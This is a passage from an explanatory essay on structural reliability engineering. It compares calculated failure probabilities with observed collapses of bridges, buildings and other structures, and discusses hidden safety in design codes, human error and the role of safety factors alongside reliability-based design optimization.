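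Crawford and Hedgepeth also found that, for lattice columns and sandwich panels, making the two buckling loads equal was not much worse than the true optimum. Bushnell accepts this but adds that the designer still needs a margin for unknown imperfections. Trusting the strength of the perfect column seems to be a greater danger than choosing the wrong shape.

Stiffened panels with equal local and overall buckling stresses do not always collapse suddenly. *Consequences of Simultaneous Local and Overall Buckling in Stiffened Panels* (2003) simulated 55 such panels, and only nine abruptly lost strength after reaching their maximum load. These simulations allowed the metal to yield, which the simplest theories do not. In *Optimum design and testing of a postbuckled stiffened panel* (2011), Lillico, Butler and colleagues optimized a panel while allowing for an initial bow. Four laboratory specimens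 failed much as their calculations had predicted.

Accounting for imperfections can make a structure less stiff. Ferrari and Sigmund repeated their optimization with limits on how the load could change just after buckling. The new columns carried at least 8% and 15% more than their predicted buckling loads, which were nearly four times the original minimum. But the columns were also 20.5% and 37.4% more flexible in ordinary use than the stiffest designs, which had no buckling requirement.

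RBDO can also treat the size of an imperfection as random. Dubourg and colleagues did this for the submarine hull, using two kinds of dent. They set each dent's mean depth at a third of the maximum in their worst-case design, with a standard deviation of half the mean. The finite-element optimization met its target β of 6, but no measurements of real hulls supported the chosen distributions. The two dent shapes were the most critical ones for the starting design. A shape that hardly matters at the start could become critical as the design changes, and Dubourg and colleagues note that a finer study would include more shapes along the way.

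### Refining a successful bridge

Engineers can remove unmodelled strength without any optimization software, by making each new version of a successful structure a little longer or lighter than the last. Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker studied this process in "Structural accidents and their causes" (1977). They examined 143 accidents, according to Engineers Ireland's *the 30 year failure cycle*, and saw a trend in which a weakness in a well-established type of bridge eventually led to a collapse. Henry Petroski, a civil engineer and historian, retold their four main cases in American Scientist (2004):

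- **The Dee Bridge, England, 1847.** Engineers had made cast-iron girders longer by joining them end to end and reinforcing them with wrought-iron bars. The Dee Bridge had the longest such span, almost 100 feet. An inspector who disliked this type of girder had approved the bridge largely because so many others seemed to work. One common explanation of the collapse is that the girder twisted sideways, an effect that had been negligible in shorter girders.
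- **The Tay Bridge, Scotland, 1879.** Its engineer, Thomas Bouch, assumed a maximum wind force barely one-fifth of what the bridge may have met on the night it fell. The official inquiry blamed weak cross-bracing. A later study of photographs suggested that passing trains had also caused metal fatigue.
- **The Quebec Bridge, Canada, 1907.** Its 1,800-foot main span would have been the longest of its type in the world. The designers underestimated the bridge's own weight, and its lower members buckled during construction. Of the 86 workers present, 75 died.
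- **The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, United States, 1940.** The design calculations took no account of the way wind could set the deck in motion. The bridge collapsed in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

Sibly and Walker argued that the engineers had generally provided the strength accepted methods required. They attributed the accidents to "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour" as designers forgot where those methods stopped being valid. Tacoma Narrows fits this account best. In the 19th century, John Roebling had added diagonal stays to suspension bridges to restrain any motion the wind might start. Later designers considered the stays redundant and left them out, while making the decks narrower and shallower. The Open University's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge failure* describes how designers gradually reduced their safety margins in pursuit of elegance and economy.

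A new type of behaviour explains the other cases less well. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than those engineers had built before, and its designer underestimated a known load. At Quebec, a royal commission found that the project was disorganized and that its main consulting engineer had never visited the site. Poor management and wrong numbers may explain that collapse at least as well as a new type of behaviour does.

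Sibly and Walker also noticed that the collapses came about 30 years apart. The pattern continued in 1970, when box-girder bridges at Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne fell during construction. Sibly and Walker speculated that each generation of engineers fails to pass on what it knows about the limits of its methods, but admitted that the interval might be a coincidence.

Coincidence is a serious possibility, since the pattern rests on five dates and the researchers had 143 accidents to choose from. A prediction based on the pattern also turned out poorly. In the early 1990s Petroski suggested that a major bridge failure might occur around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge. By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically. Petroski then argued that two swaying footbridges, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London,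 fulfilled the prediction. Both had to close soon after opening, but neither collapsed. Almost any 30-year period will contain a suitable case if swaying counts as failure and the type of bridge can be changed afterwards.

The footbridges are still good evidence of a failure mode that the calculation left out. People push slightly sideways as they walk, at half the frequency of their footsteps, and designers had not accounted for this force. Once the deck began to sway, walkers fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. The Paris bridge swayed on opening day although it had passed a test in which 150 people danced to a beat chosen to reveal vibration problems.

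These bridges show that a design can pass every accepted check and still fail in a way that none of the checks covered. A strict target β for the strength of the Tacoma Narrows cables would not have prevented the collapse if the model had treated wind as a steady load. The bridges are not evidence about RBDO's track record, because their engineers did not use it, and Sibly and Walker's first four cases all predate the method. A list of collapses also cannot show how often gradual refinement ends badly, since it leaves out the types of bridge that engineers refined for decades without trouble.

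Before Tacoma Narrows fell, several suspension bridges of the 1930s had moved unexpectedly in the wind, and engineers had added cables to steady them. An optimizer can go from a sturdy design to an extremely slender one in a single run, without anyone building the intermediate designs that might have given a similar warning.

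## Comparing calculated probabilities with actual collapses

Collapses also give researchers a way to check the calculated probabilities. For any type of structure, they can count how many collapse in a year, divide by how many exist, and compare the result with published reliability calculations. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, did this for eight types. The table gives the median calculated probability and the median observed frequency, both per year:

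| Structure | Number worldwide | Calculated failure probability | Observed collapse frequency | Calculated ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 5.25 million | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| Dams | 950,000 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 |
| Tunnels | 125,000 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | 65 million | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 |
| Buildings | 2 billion | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 |
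| Stadiums | 5,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 |
| Wind turbines | 450,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 |
| Nuclear power plants | 600 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9 |

(Proske prints a ratio of 2.5 for stadiums, but the two figures in that row give 8.5.)

Seven of the eight ratios are above 1, so most types of structure seem to collapse somewhat less often than engineers calculate. Proske calls the difference implicit safety and attributes it to quality control, conservative assumptions and other protection that the calculation omits. *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges* (Proske, 2019) earlier reported good agreement for bridges.

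The amount of evidence behind each row in the table varies widely. At the listed frequencies, about 600 of the world's bridges would collapse each year, while the 600 nuclear plants would have one event in about 72 years. Nuclear power is only about 70 years old, so a single event more or less would greatly change the ratio for nuclear plants.

### Counting collapses

*Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) gives a figure of 3.3 collapses per million buildings per year. Over 50 years, that adds up to about 1.7 in 10,000, which corresponds to a β of 3.6. This is close to the European target of 3.8, but the collapse figure excludes earthquakes and floods. Between 2015 and 2020, earthquakes alone destroyed 30,000 to 115,000 houses a year, a frequency 7 to 27 times that of all the causes the paper counted combined.

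The researchers estimate that including earthquakes and floods would multiply the observed collapse frequency of 3.3 in a million by 3 to 20. Including studies of such events also raises the median calculated probability, to 6 in 10,000. They conclude that the calculated value then ranges from slightly below the observed one to well over 20 times as high. The lower end of this range is wrong, because 20 times 3.3 in a million is about 7 in 100,000, not the 7 in 10,000 they print. With the corrected figure, the calculated value is 9 to 60 times the observed one. The modest ratio of 3.2 therefore depends heavily on which hazards the researchers leave out.

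The two columns also measure different events. In most calculations, failure means the load exceeds the resistance at one place in one member. A collapse means all or a large part of a building has come down or is beyond repair. An overloaded beam may sag and pass some of its load to neighbouring beams without anything falling, so the calculated probability should exceed the collapse frequency even if every input is correct.

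*Dataset of bridge collapses in Italy spanning more than 25 years (2000–2025)* (Paolini, Civera and colleagues, 2025) lists 250 bridge collapses in Italy between January 2000 and July 2025. The count includes total and partial collapses, two categories taken from the New York State Department of Transportation. In a total collapse, the main members of at least one span have deformed so badly that no traffic lane is passable. In a partial collapse, main members have failed and the bridge is unsafe, but parts of it may still be usable.

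D'Angelo, Civera and colleagues (2025), in *Bridge collapses in Italy across the 21st century*, analysed collapses up to 2023. Nobody had kept an archive of Italian collapses, so they searched newspapers, official reports and satellite images. They probably missed some small bridges, especially in the early 2000s, for which they found little public information. They also had trouble calculating failure rates because Italy's registries of existing bridges are incomplete.

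In American data, the collapse frequency can depend heavily on how collapses are counted. According to *Bridge Failure*, a page from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), 503 American bridges failed between 1989 and 2000, 386 of them in service (about 32 a year) and the rest during construction. The same page cites a 2014 estimate of 128 collapses a year, with a range of 87 to 222. The country has roughly 600,000 bridges, so 128 collapses a year is an annual frequency of 2.1 in 10,000, slightly above Proske's calculated median for bridges. If this estimate is typical, the implicit safety in the first row of the table disappears.

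### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Calculated failure probabilities are often higher than actual collapse rates. Engineers usually derive strength formulas from tests on separate members, such as a beam without the floor slab that would stiffen it in a building. They also tend to ignore restraint from neighbouring parts. Proske notes that load tests on finished structures can reveal the strength these calculations leave out.

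Observed frequencies, on the other hand, include collapses from gross errors and other causes that the calculation omits. These two discrepancies have opposite effects and can cancel out.

If 80% of bridge collapses come from floods, collisions and mistakes that strength calculations leave out, only 0.23 in 10,000 bridges collapse each year in the way the calculations describe. The calculated 2.0 in 10,000 would then be more than eight times too high for those collapses, even though it is within a factor of two of the rate for all collapses. An engineer who replaced the conservative strength formula with an accurate one would improve the calculation but move the result further from the overall rate. With RBDO, the optimizer would also respond to the lower calculated probability by removing material.

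Using medians causes another problem, because a group's collapse frequency equals the average failure probability of its members, which can be far above the median. If a third of buildings have a yearly failure probability of 1 in 10 million, a third have 1 in 100,000 and a third have 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000, but about 34 in 100,000 of the buildings will collapse each year. Proske and Schmid's calculated values range from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹, and they say that their 21 studies do not represent the building stock, so we can infer little about the average from the median.

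Some of the calculated probabilities that the comparison treats as yearly may also cover 50 years. Proske and Schmid include a 1982 paper by Ellingwood and Galambos, two members of the team behind the 1980 American study, with failure probabilities of 3.47 × 10⁻³ and 6.87 × 10⁻⁴. These are exactly the values for a β of 2.7 and 3.2, which look like the 1980 study's 50-year indices. If they are, the comparison overstates the yearly probabilities by a factor of about 50.

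*Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reports that many scholars have found the opposite, with calculated reliability higher than observed reliability, and that they often blame human error for the gap. The disagreement may come partly from the calculations used. Ren and colleagues discuss the reliability implied by design codes, while Proske uses calculations for particular structures. Bridges collapse about 90 times as often as the European one-year target allows, and buildings about 2.5 times as often, even excluding earthquakes and floods. Buildings collapse only about a quarter as often as the looser JCSS target allows.

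### What makes structures collapse

D'Angelo and colleagues attribute 80.5% of the 246 Italian bridge collapses between 2000 and 2023 to hydraulic causes, such as a river washing the soil from under a foundation. The collapses killed 70 people. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues observe that structural systems do not typically fail because of a peak in a conventional load, the event that most reliability calculations describe.

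A flood can also destroy many bridges at once. Proske reports at least 62 collapses in Germany's flood of July 2021. A frequency calculated from a few years without such a flood can therefore be misleadingly low, and past frequencies may not predict future ones well if the weather is changing. *Extreme natural events and bridge collapses* links more than 70% of the collapses caused by natural hazards in Italy between 2018 and 2024 to extreme rainfall.

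*KI/ML-based Analysis and Interpretation of the IABSE-Bridge Collapse Database* reports that concrete bridges collapse significantly less often than steel or timber ones, and suggests that their heavy dead weight makes them more robust in floods and collisions. This is only a hypothesis, since concrete bridges may also differ from the others in age, span and location. But if it is right, an optimizer that minimizes weight and considers only traffic loads would remove some of the weight that protects the bridge in a flood.

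Human error seems to play a much smaller role in the Italian data than elsewhere. D'Angelo and colleagues classify 16.3% of the collapses as human-caused, whereas Ren and colleagues say many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. Much of the difference probably comes from classification. Paolini and colleagues assign each cause to a fixed category, and "hydraulic" always counts as natural. If a structure collapses because its designer made the foundation too shallow for a river known to flood, they classify the collapse as natural, but another researcher could reasonably call it a design error.

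Ren and colleagues cite four papers for the 60% to 90% figure, two by Ellingwood and two by Mark Stewart, all published between 1987 and 2001. They did not calculate it from the 216 documents they kept from the 5,331 found in a Scopus search in February 2022, so its basis is narrower than the size of their review suggests. The review does support the broader claim that researchers widely regard human error as the main cause of structural failures.

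Ren and colleagues mainly object to investigations that stop once they find an error. A finding of "design error" identifies someone to blame but doesn't explain why the mistake made sense to that person at the time, or why nobody caught it. The reason may be a tight deadline, a small budget for checking or poor communication between firms. After part of a car park at Eindhoven Airport collapsed during construction in 2017, the Dutch Safety Board found that the direct cause was a failure to understand the consequences of the floor design. The deeper lessons were about a culture of blame and a reluctance to learn from incidents in the Dutch construction industry.

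Stewart tested people on 25 small design tasks and found an average error rate of 1.63%. At that rate, a design that takes 50 such steps has a 56% chance of containing at least one error before anyone checks it, if errors are independent. Many buildings that never collapse must therefore have had design errors too, so the label alone doesn't show which errors are dangerous. To learn that, investigators would have to compare the collapsed buildings with ones that stayed up.

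Proske cites research in which lack of knowledge caused over half of bridge collapses before 1900 but causes almost none today, while the share caused by natural hazards rose from 5% to 30%. Bridge collapses have also become less frequent, by a factor that Proske extrapolates to about 4.7 per century. Better codes probably contributed to this decline, but so did better maintenance.

### What the calculated number means

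Engineers disagree about whether collapse counts can confirm or refute a failure probability. One view treats the probability as a frequency, so if N similar structures each have a yearly failure probability p, about pNT of them should fail in T years. This view is attractive because owners of many structures need such estimates. For 14,000 bridges, the European one-year target implies one collapse in about 55 years, while Proske's worldwide frequency implies 1.6 collapses a year.

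JCSS's *Annex D* rules out interpreting calculated failure probabilities in structural design as actual failure frequencies. That interpretation would require a great deal of data on every load and strength, and conditions that do not change. A calculated probability can still be interpreted conditionally, as the share of structures that would fail if the statistical models were correct.

Under the formal reading, failure probabilities serve only to compare designs, so no number of collapses could prove one wrong. Such a probability is little help to an owner deciding whether to close a bridge, because without an absolute meaning it cannot be multiplied by the cost of a collapse to give an expected loss.

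If the probability is a degree of belief, as JCSS prefers, a single collapse does not refute it. But such beliefs should still be right on average, so collapse counts are relevant evidence. If structures with a calculated collapse probability of 1 in 100,000 kept collapsing ten times as often, engineers would have to conclude that their judgement was too optimistic or that causes outside the model were responsible.

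In their 2025 paper on this dispute, Proske, Vrouwenvelder and colleagues describe probabilistic methods as a kind of bookkeeping that keeps the probabilities of different outcomes consistent with the engineer's models, observations and other information. On this view, a calculated probability can be consistent with that information and still differ from the collapse frequency, because the engineer did not include every cause of collapse in the calculation.

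Some researchers use the collapse record directly. *Correction of collapse probability of bridges* criticizes the claim in the literature that calculated probabilities have no connection to collapse frequencies, and offers factors to correct the calculated value for a bridge's material, type and structural system. Proske and Standtke (2025), in *Risk assessment of all Swiss railway and highway bridges*, start from observed collapse frequencies instead of calculated probabilities and adjust them for each of about 14,000 bridges. This method automatically accounts for floods and mistakes, at least to the extent that they contributed to past collapses, but it cannot show how a new and unusual design will behave.

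### Bringing human error into the design problem

In *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* (1983), Ditlevsen proposed that engineers state a structure's safety as two numbers: the theoretical failure probability, calculated as if gross errors did not exist, and some measure of how prone the structure is to failure from gross errors. Ditlevsen was responding to proposals to merge the two, for example by using fuzzy sets to express judgements about error. Ditlevsen described structural optimization as a problem with two independent variables.

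Keeping the calculated failure probability separate from the chance of gross error shows where spending would reduce risk the most. Suppose the bar in tension has a calculated failure probability of 7 in 100,000 and a further 30 in 100,000 chance of failing from a gross error that extra steel would not prevent. Raising β from 3.8 to 4.7 takes 21% more steel and reduces the total failure probability by about a fifth. Halving the chance of a gross error reduces it by about 40%. An RBDO routine would never find the second option, because its only variable is the area of the bar.

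The second number is hard to measure. An engineer can judge that a familiar design built by an experienced contractor is less error-prone than a novel one built in a hurry, but it is hard to say by how much. The two numbers are also not fully independent in practice, because a very slender optimized member may be harder to build correctly, and extra strength compensates for some mistakes.

Robert Melchers, an Australian engineer, wants probability models to include human intervention. The load on a bridge depends on whether anyone enforces its weight limit, and the strength of a beam depends on whether anyone enforces the minimum quality of its materials. He argues that the probability distributions should reflect how well such rules are enforced, particularly for existing structures, and that leaving this out is one reason calculated reliability may not match reality.

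Enforcement could greatly affect the bar's failure probability. Suppose 1 bar in 100 is made from the wrong steel, with a mean strength 40% below the specified value. Such a bar fails about 9% of the time, so the average failure probability across all bars is 9.6 in 10,000, or 13 times the target, even though the engineer's formula is correct for the other 99% of bars. If stricter checks of deliveries reduce the share of wrong steel to 1 in 1,000, the average falls to 1.6 in 10,000, about twice the target.

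Modelling errors in this way requires data. Melchers began collecting some by testing 423 engineering students on three basic tasks: looking up values in tables, doing calculations and ranking numbers. Melchers and Stewart then developed simulations of how such errors affect a finished design. Ren and colleagues report that researchers still lack up-to-date error rates for individual design and construction tasks. They also warn that many models represent an error by changing the distribution of a load or strength, which does not work for errors of omission. A failure mode that the designer forgot, for example, has to be added to the model as a new limit state.

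Other researchers doubt that human error belongs in the calculation. Ellingwood argued that quality assurance should deal with it, and Ren and colleagues suggest that this view helped reduce research on error models after 2000. Vrouwenvelder wrote in 2014 that structural reliability analysis and human reliability analysis were still separate in structural design, and that a meaningful connection between them was far away.

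### What the record can show about optimized designs

The collapse data mostly concern structures that engineers designed with safety factors. Many predate the calibrated codes, and standards for some hazards have changed greatly. Proske says that Swiss earthquake design has been adequate by current standards only since 2003, so only about 15% of the country's 2.5 million structures would meet those standards. The data therefore test many generations of codes and the maintenance that followed.

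Collapse records provide almost no evidence about RBDO. Paolini and colleagues record 16 details of each collapse, including location, use, severity and cause, but not how the engineer chose the dimensions. Proske's figures do not separate optimized structures from others either. A separate record of structures designed by full RBDO would probably be small, since engineers use full probabilistic calculations mainly in research.

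Checking calculated probabilities against actual collapses would require a large record. Suppose that engineers had used RBDO to design 1,000 buildings with a 50-year β of 3.8, and that the true failure probability was ten times the calculated one. The chance that none had collapsed after 50 years would still be about 49%. Ruling out a tenfold error with 95% confidence would take about 4,100 such buildings with no collapses in 50 years. Even this estimate assumes that the buildings fail independently, but designs produced with the same software and the same load model could all share a flaw that appears only in a rare storm.

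## Keeping safety factors alongside the probability

When engineers cannot check a calculated failure probability against actual collapses, they can still make the structure stronger than the calculation requires. Building codes already add extra strength, partly by accident. Code calibration sets the official safety factors, but the load maps and simplified formulas used with them often add strength that nobody deliberately included to meet a target. An engineer who switches to RBDO with more accurate models can remove this extra strength without noticing.

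### What a code's margin contains

At a β of 3.8, the bar in tension has a mean strength 2.63 times its mean load. An engineer using a code would start from characteristic values, which are deliberately cautious estimates of strength and load. Suppose the code uses a strength that 95% of specimens exceed, here 0.836, and a load with a 2% chance of being exceeded, here 1.70. These two values alone require an area of 2.03, so the partial factors have to multiply it by 1.30 to reach 2.63.

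So far, the whole margin has been needed to meet the target. Now suppose that the code's load map overstates both the mean and the standard deviation of the load by 25%. The same rules then give an area of 3.29. An engineer who trusts the map calculates a β of 3.8, but under the correct load β is 4.84 and the failure probability is about 6 in 10 million, more than 100 times lower than the engineer's β implies. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, calls this hidden safety, the difference between a code design's failure probability under the code's own models and under the best possible models.

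TUM's *Structural design code of the 21th century* explains that hidden safety is common because code writers usually err on the safe side when they simplify their models. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers rarely learn a structure's real reserves of strength, since most structures never collapse.

### When a better model removes hidden safety

A more accurate model has two opposite effects on safety. It removes the cautious bias, which makes designs weaker on average. It also lets engineers put the material where the loads are, which makes failures less likely.

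Suppose a code overstates the load by 50% at half of all sites and gets it right at the rest. The average bar has an area of 3.29, and the average failure probability is 3.6 in 100,000. If engineers use the correct load everywhere, every bar has an area of 2.63 and the average failure probability doubles. They could return the failure probability to its old average by making each bar 4% larger, and would still use 17% less steel than before.

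Suppose the code overstates the load by 60% at half the sites and understates it by 10% at the other half. The average area is again 3.29, but the average failure probability is 2.4 in 10,000, because the bars are too weak at the sites where the load is understated. Designing for the correct load here reduces the failure probability by more than two-thirds and uses 20% less steel.

Teichgräber's thesis, which summarizes joint work with Jochen Köhler and Daniel Straub, measures both effects for wind. The European code multiplies four quantities to get the wind load: the wind pressure at the site, an exposure coefficient for terrain and height, a force coefficient for the building's shape, and a structural factor for gusts and vibration. The thesis compares this with a more advanced method that uses wind records from the site and wind-tunnel tests:

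| Part of the wind model replaced | Required strength, relative to the code | Failure probability, relative to the code | Extra factor on wind that restores the old safety | Required strength with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Exposure coefficient | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Force coefficient | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Structural factor | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
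| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

Replacing all four parts lowers the required strength by 38% and raises the failure probability more than fourfold. An extra factor of 1.20 on wind brings the average failure probability back to the code's 3 in 100,000 a year, and the required strength is still 30% lower than before the replacement.

The wind pressure and the exposure coefficient show why accuracy matters as well as bias. For both, the correct value averages 80% of the code's value, but the code's errors in wind pressure vary about twice as much from site to site. Correcting those errors therefore makes up for nearly all of the margin lost by removing the bias, whereas correcting the exposure coefficient triples the failure probability. The structural factor has no bias to remove, so better modelling makes the design safer.

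These results depend on how accurate each model is. Teichgräber checked the wind pressure against records from 265 German weather stations, but found no data to confirm the assumed errors in the exposure coefficient or the structural factor. The required strength isn't the same as the amount of material, and the study left out serviceability limits such as sway.

### Traffic on new and existing bridges

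Hidden safety was far larger in Teichgräber's traffic example. It compares two designs for each of 27 variants of a concrete motorway bridge, one using the European traffic model and the other using 100 years of simulated traffic based on measurements from German motorways. Designing with the simulated traffic reduced the reinforcing steel by 29% on average and multiplied the calculated failure probability by about six million (6.8 orders of magnitude).

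Even so, the lighter bridges had calculated failure probabilities between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 billion. Both sets of figures are too low to be believable collapse rates, since roughly 1 in 10,000 of the world's bridges collapses each year. The bridges were far stronger than their traffic required, but most of the danger to bridges has other causes. The extra steel might protect against some of them, but the study did not test this.

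A simpler model with less extreme assumptions gave an average annual failure probability of 4.9 in 100 million for bridges designed with the code and 31 in 100 million for bridges designed with the simulation. The second probability is about six times the first, which the thesis uses as the target, so new bridges designed with the simulation would need an extra safety factor. The thesis reaches the same conclusion, although it mistakenly describes the second probability as below the target.

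The same simulation worked better for judging existing bridges. Teichgräber assumed that traffic loads had grown by 30%, which raised the average failure probability of the code-designed bridges to 1.1 in 100,000. Teichgräber then accepted only the bridges that were at least as strong as the simulation required. The accepted bridges, 69% of the total, had an average failure probability of 1.7 in 100 million, lower than the average before traffic grew.

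An accepted bridge keeps any strength beyond the requirement, but RBDO can trim a new design until it has none. An engineer who takes a target β from a standard and optimizes with accurate models therefore loses the hidden safety that code designs had. Teichgräber proposes recalibrating the target by using the accurate models to assess the code designs.

### Where aircraft get their safety

Aircraft structures also have several layers of margin. Designers of passenger aircraft apply a safety factor of 1.5 to the load. In *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, Acar, Kale and Haftka calculate that this factor alone corresponds to a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. When they add certification tests and conservative values for material strength, the probability falls to about 1 in 10 million. They suggest that conservative load specifications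 and redundancy, the structure's capacity to carry the load after losing a member, may explain why real aircraft are even safer.

For comparison, Acar, Kale and colleagues (2006), in *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes*, put the actual probability of structural failure at around 1 in 100 million per flight segment. The calculated probability comes from a simple model of one representative structure, so its closeness to the accident record may be partly luck. But the safety factor of 1.5 alone cannot explain the record.

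Acar, Kale and Haftka (2007) also ranked an extra safety factor among the weaker measures in *Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety*. An extra load factor of 1.5 was less effective than certification testing, which was less effective than reducing errors in the calculations. Reducing the variability of materials and loads was more effective than all three.

Errors in calculated strength are common. *Reliability-Based Econometrics of Aerospace Structural Systems* (Thomas, 1974) cites studies in which 32% to 65% of large aerospace structures failed in some way below their predicted failure load. With a safety factor of 1.5, a structure that is 20% weaker than predicted can still carry 1.2 times its expected load. The factor provides this protection even if the designer doesn't know how likely such an error is.

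The 2007 comparison also found that, as designers add safety measures, the failure probability falls but becomes more uncertain, so the calculated probabilities are least trustworthy for the safest designs.

### Dangers without a meaningful probability

Doorn and Hansson conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011) that engineers need both. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but think most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. Hansson had argued in *Safe Design* (2006) that safe design includes preparing for such dangers as well as reducing estimated probabilities.

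One reply is that an engineer can always assign a probability. Vrouwenvelder writes that the Bayesian approach should in principle handle every uncertainty, though in practice engineers still rely on other safety concepts too. For the bar, the engineer would give the Gumbel load a weight when averaging the failure probability.

The design depends on the weight, which may be little more than a guess. The 10% chance considered earlier required 12% more steel than the original bar, whereas a 1% chance requires only about 1% more and a 50% chance 30% more. If the engineer has no evidence to choose between these weights, picking one is much like picking a safety factor.

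A factor can have a clear meaning without such a weight. If an engineer adds 20% to the bar's area, the bar still has a β of 3.8 when every load is 20% higher than the model predicts. The 20% is the size of the error the design can tolerate, however likely that error is. But the engineer still has to decide whether 20% is enough, which is hard without some idea of how large the errors tend to be.

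In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell describe these rules as methods for making decisions, not as criteria for whether a decision is right. They think engineers use the rules partly because they are simple and partly because engineers can't, or won't, wait for complete data. On this view, a safety factor may be a reasonable choice for a designer with a deadline even if a better analysis would have given a different number.

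### The case against a fixed factor

Freudenthal wanted the failure probability to replace the safety factor. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that strength divided by load is itself a random quantity, so a single value has no engineering significance except as the middle of a distribution. The bar's ratio of 2.63, for example, corresponded to very different failure probabilities depending on how much the load varied.

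The history of the factors supports this criticism. Teichgräber recounts that British designers in the early 20th century used a factor of 2.0 for reinforcing steel. In 1939 the British Standards Institution reduced it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension because of the wartime steel shortage. After the war, engineers considered the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. If 1.7 was adequate, the original factor had wasted steel for decades, and engineers could not have learned this from its value alone.

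Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, provide a modern example of the cost of margins. They optimized a pair of telecommunication satellites launched together, with the aim of maximizing how long one of them could hold its position before running out of propellant. Two limits were active: the time the satellite took to reach its final orbit and the amount of propellant it could carry. The researchers compared RBDO with ordinary optimization that tightened both limits by one, two or three standard deviations:

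| Method | Lifetime, years | Chance of exceeding the time limit | Chance of exceeding the propellant limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 20.43 | 50% | 50% |
| One standard deviation | 20.08 | 18% | 16% |
| Two standard deviations | 19.74 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Three standard deviations | 19.41 | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| RBDO | 20.09 | 0.00% | 0.26% |

RBDO reduced the lifetime by about four months, while the three-deviation margin reduced it by about a year. The study's main figure, a 66% smaller loss of performance, comes from this comparison. The smallest margin gave almost the same lifetime as RBDO but left a 16% to 18% chance of breaking each limit. Sapin and colleagues conclude that the margins worsened the objective unnecessarily and gave no guarantee of reliability in advance. The designer had to run a separate reliability analysis to find out how safe each design was. However, each step of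 the optimization took about 100 times as long with RBDO.

However, the size of the saving is hard to explain. A 0.26% chance of exceeding a limit corresponds to a margin of about 2.8 standard deviations. If the scatter is similar in both designs, the RBDO design also satisfies the two-deviation margins, yet with those margins the optimizer found a lifetime of only 19.74 years. The runs with margins may have stopped before reaching the best design, in which case part of the saving came from a better search.

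RBDO's guarantee also depends on the assumption that the study's 18 uncertain quantities are normally distributed with the stated means and standard deviations. The satellite example is good evidence that generic margins handle known scatter inefficiently. It doesn't test Doorn and Hansson's claim, because it includes no danger that the researchers failed to model.

### Adding 20% to the bar

Suppose the engineer finds the optimal area of 2.63 and then adds 20%, for an area of 3.16. If the load is normally distributed, the failure probability falls from 7 in 100,000 to 1.6 in a million, a 45-fold reduction. If the load actually follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability falls from 1.9 in 1,000 to 3.3 in 10,000. The extra steel removes more than four-fifths of the risk the engineer did not know about, but the bar is still between four and five times as likely to fail as the target allows.

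The same 20% gives much more protection to the earlier bar, which has a steadier load and an area of 1.77. It cuts that bar's failure probability under a Gumbel load from 3.6 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 100,000, well within the target. The fixed factor is too small for one bar and larger than necessary for the other, even though the engineer made the same mistake about both.

Some causes of failure do not depend on the area at all. For example, an installer might leave out the pin that connects the bar to the rest of the structure. Suppose that causes of this kind have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. This is the bar's latent failure probability, the part that stays the same when the bar is made stronger. The table shows failures per 1,000 bars under the Gumbel load:

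| Cause of failure | Area 2.63 | Area 3.16 | Area 3.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load exceeds strength | 1.9 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Causes that do not depend on area | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.04 |

The first 20% of extra steel cuts the total failure probability by more than half, but the next 20% cuts it by only about a fifth. No amount of steel can bring it below 1 in 1,000, which is about 14 times the target.

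This helps to explain why an engineer named Allen called safety factors "essentially ineffective against most failures due to human error," while accepting that they help somewhat. Ren and colleagues, who quote Allen in their review of human error, add that a partial factor does not affect how often people make errors or how large the errors are.

Extra strength does help with mistakes that only make a member weaker. If a bar is made from the wrong steel, 40% weaker than specified, adding 20% more area lowers its probability of failure under the normal load from about 9% to 2.7%. That reduction is worthwhile but only about threefold, compared with 45-fold for a bar made of the right steel.

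Thorburn and MacArthur worry that too much emphasis on partial factors hides the real risk of failure. They think that adjusting the factors affects economy and serviceability, and that gross errors in design or construction are the greatest danger to the public.

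## Redundancy, testing and inspection

Extra steel does not help a bar if its connecting pin was left out, but a second bar with its own pin could still carry the load. A test before the structure enters service could reveal the missing pin, and regular inspections could find a pin that works loose later.

### Beck's two-bar study

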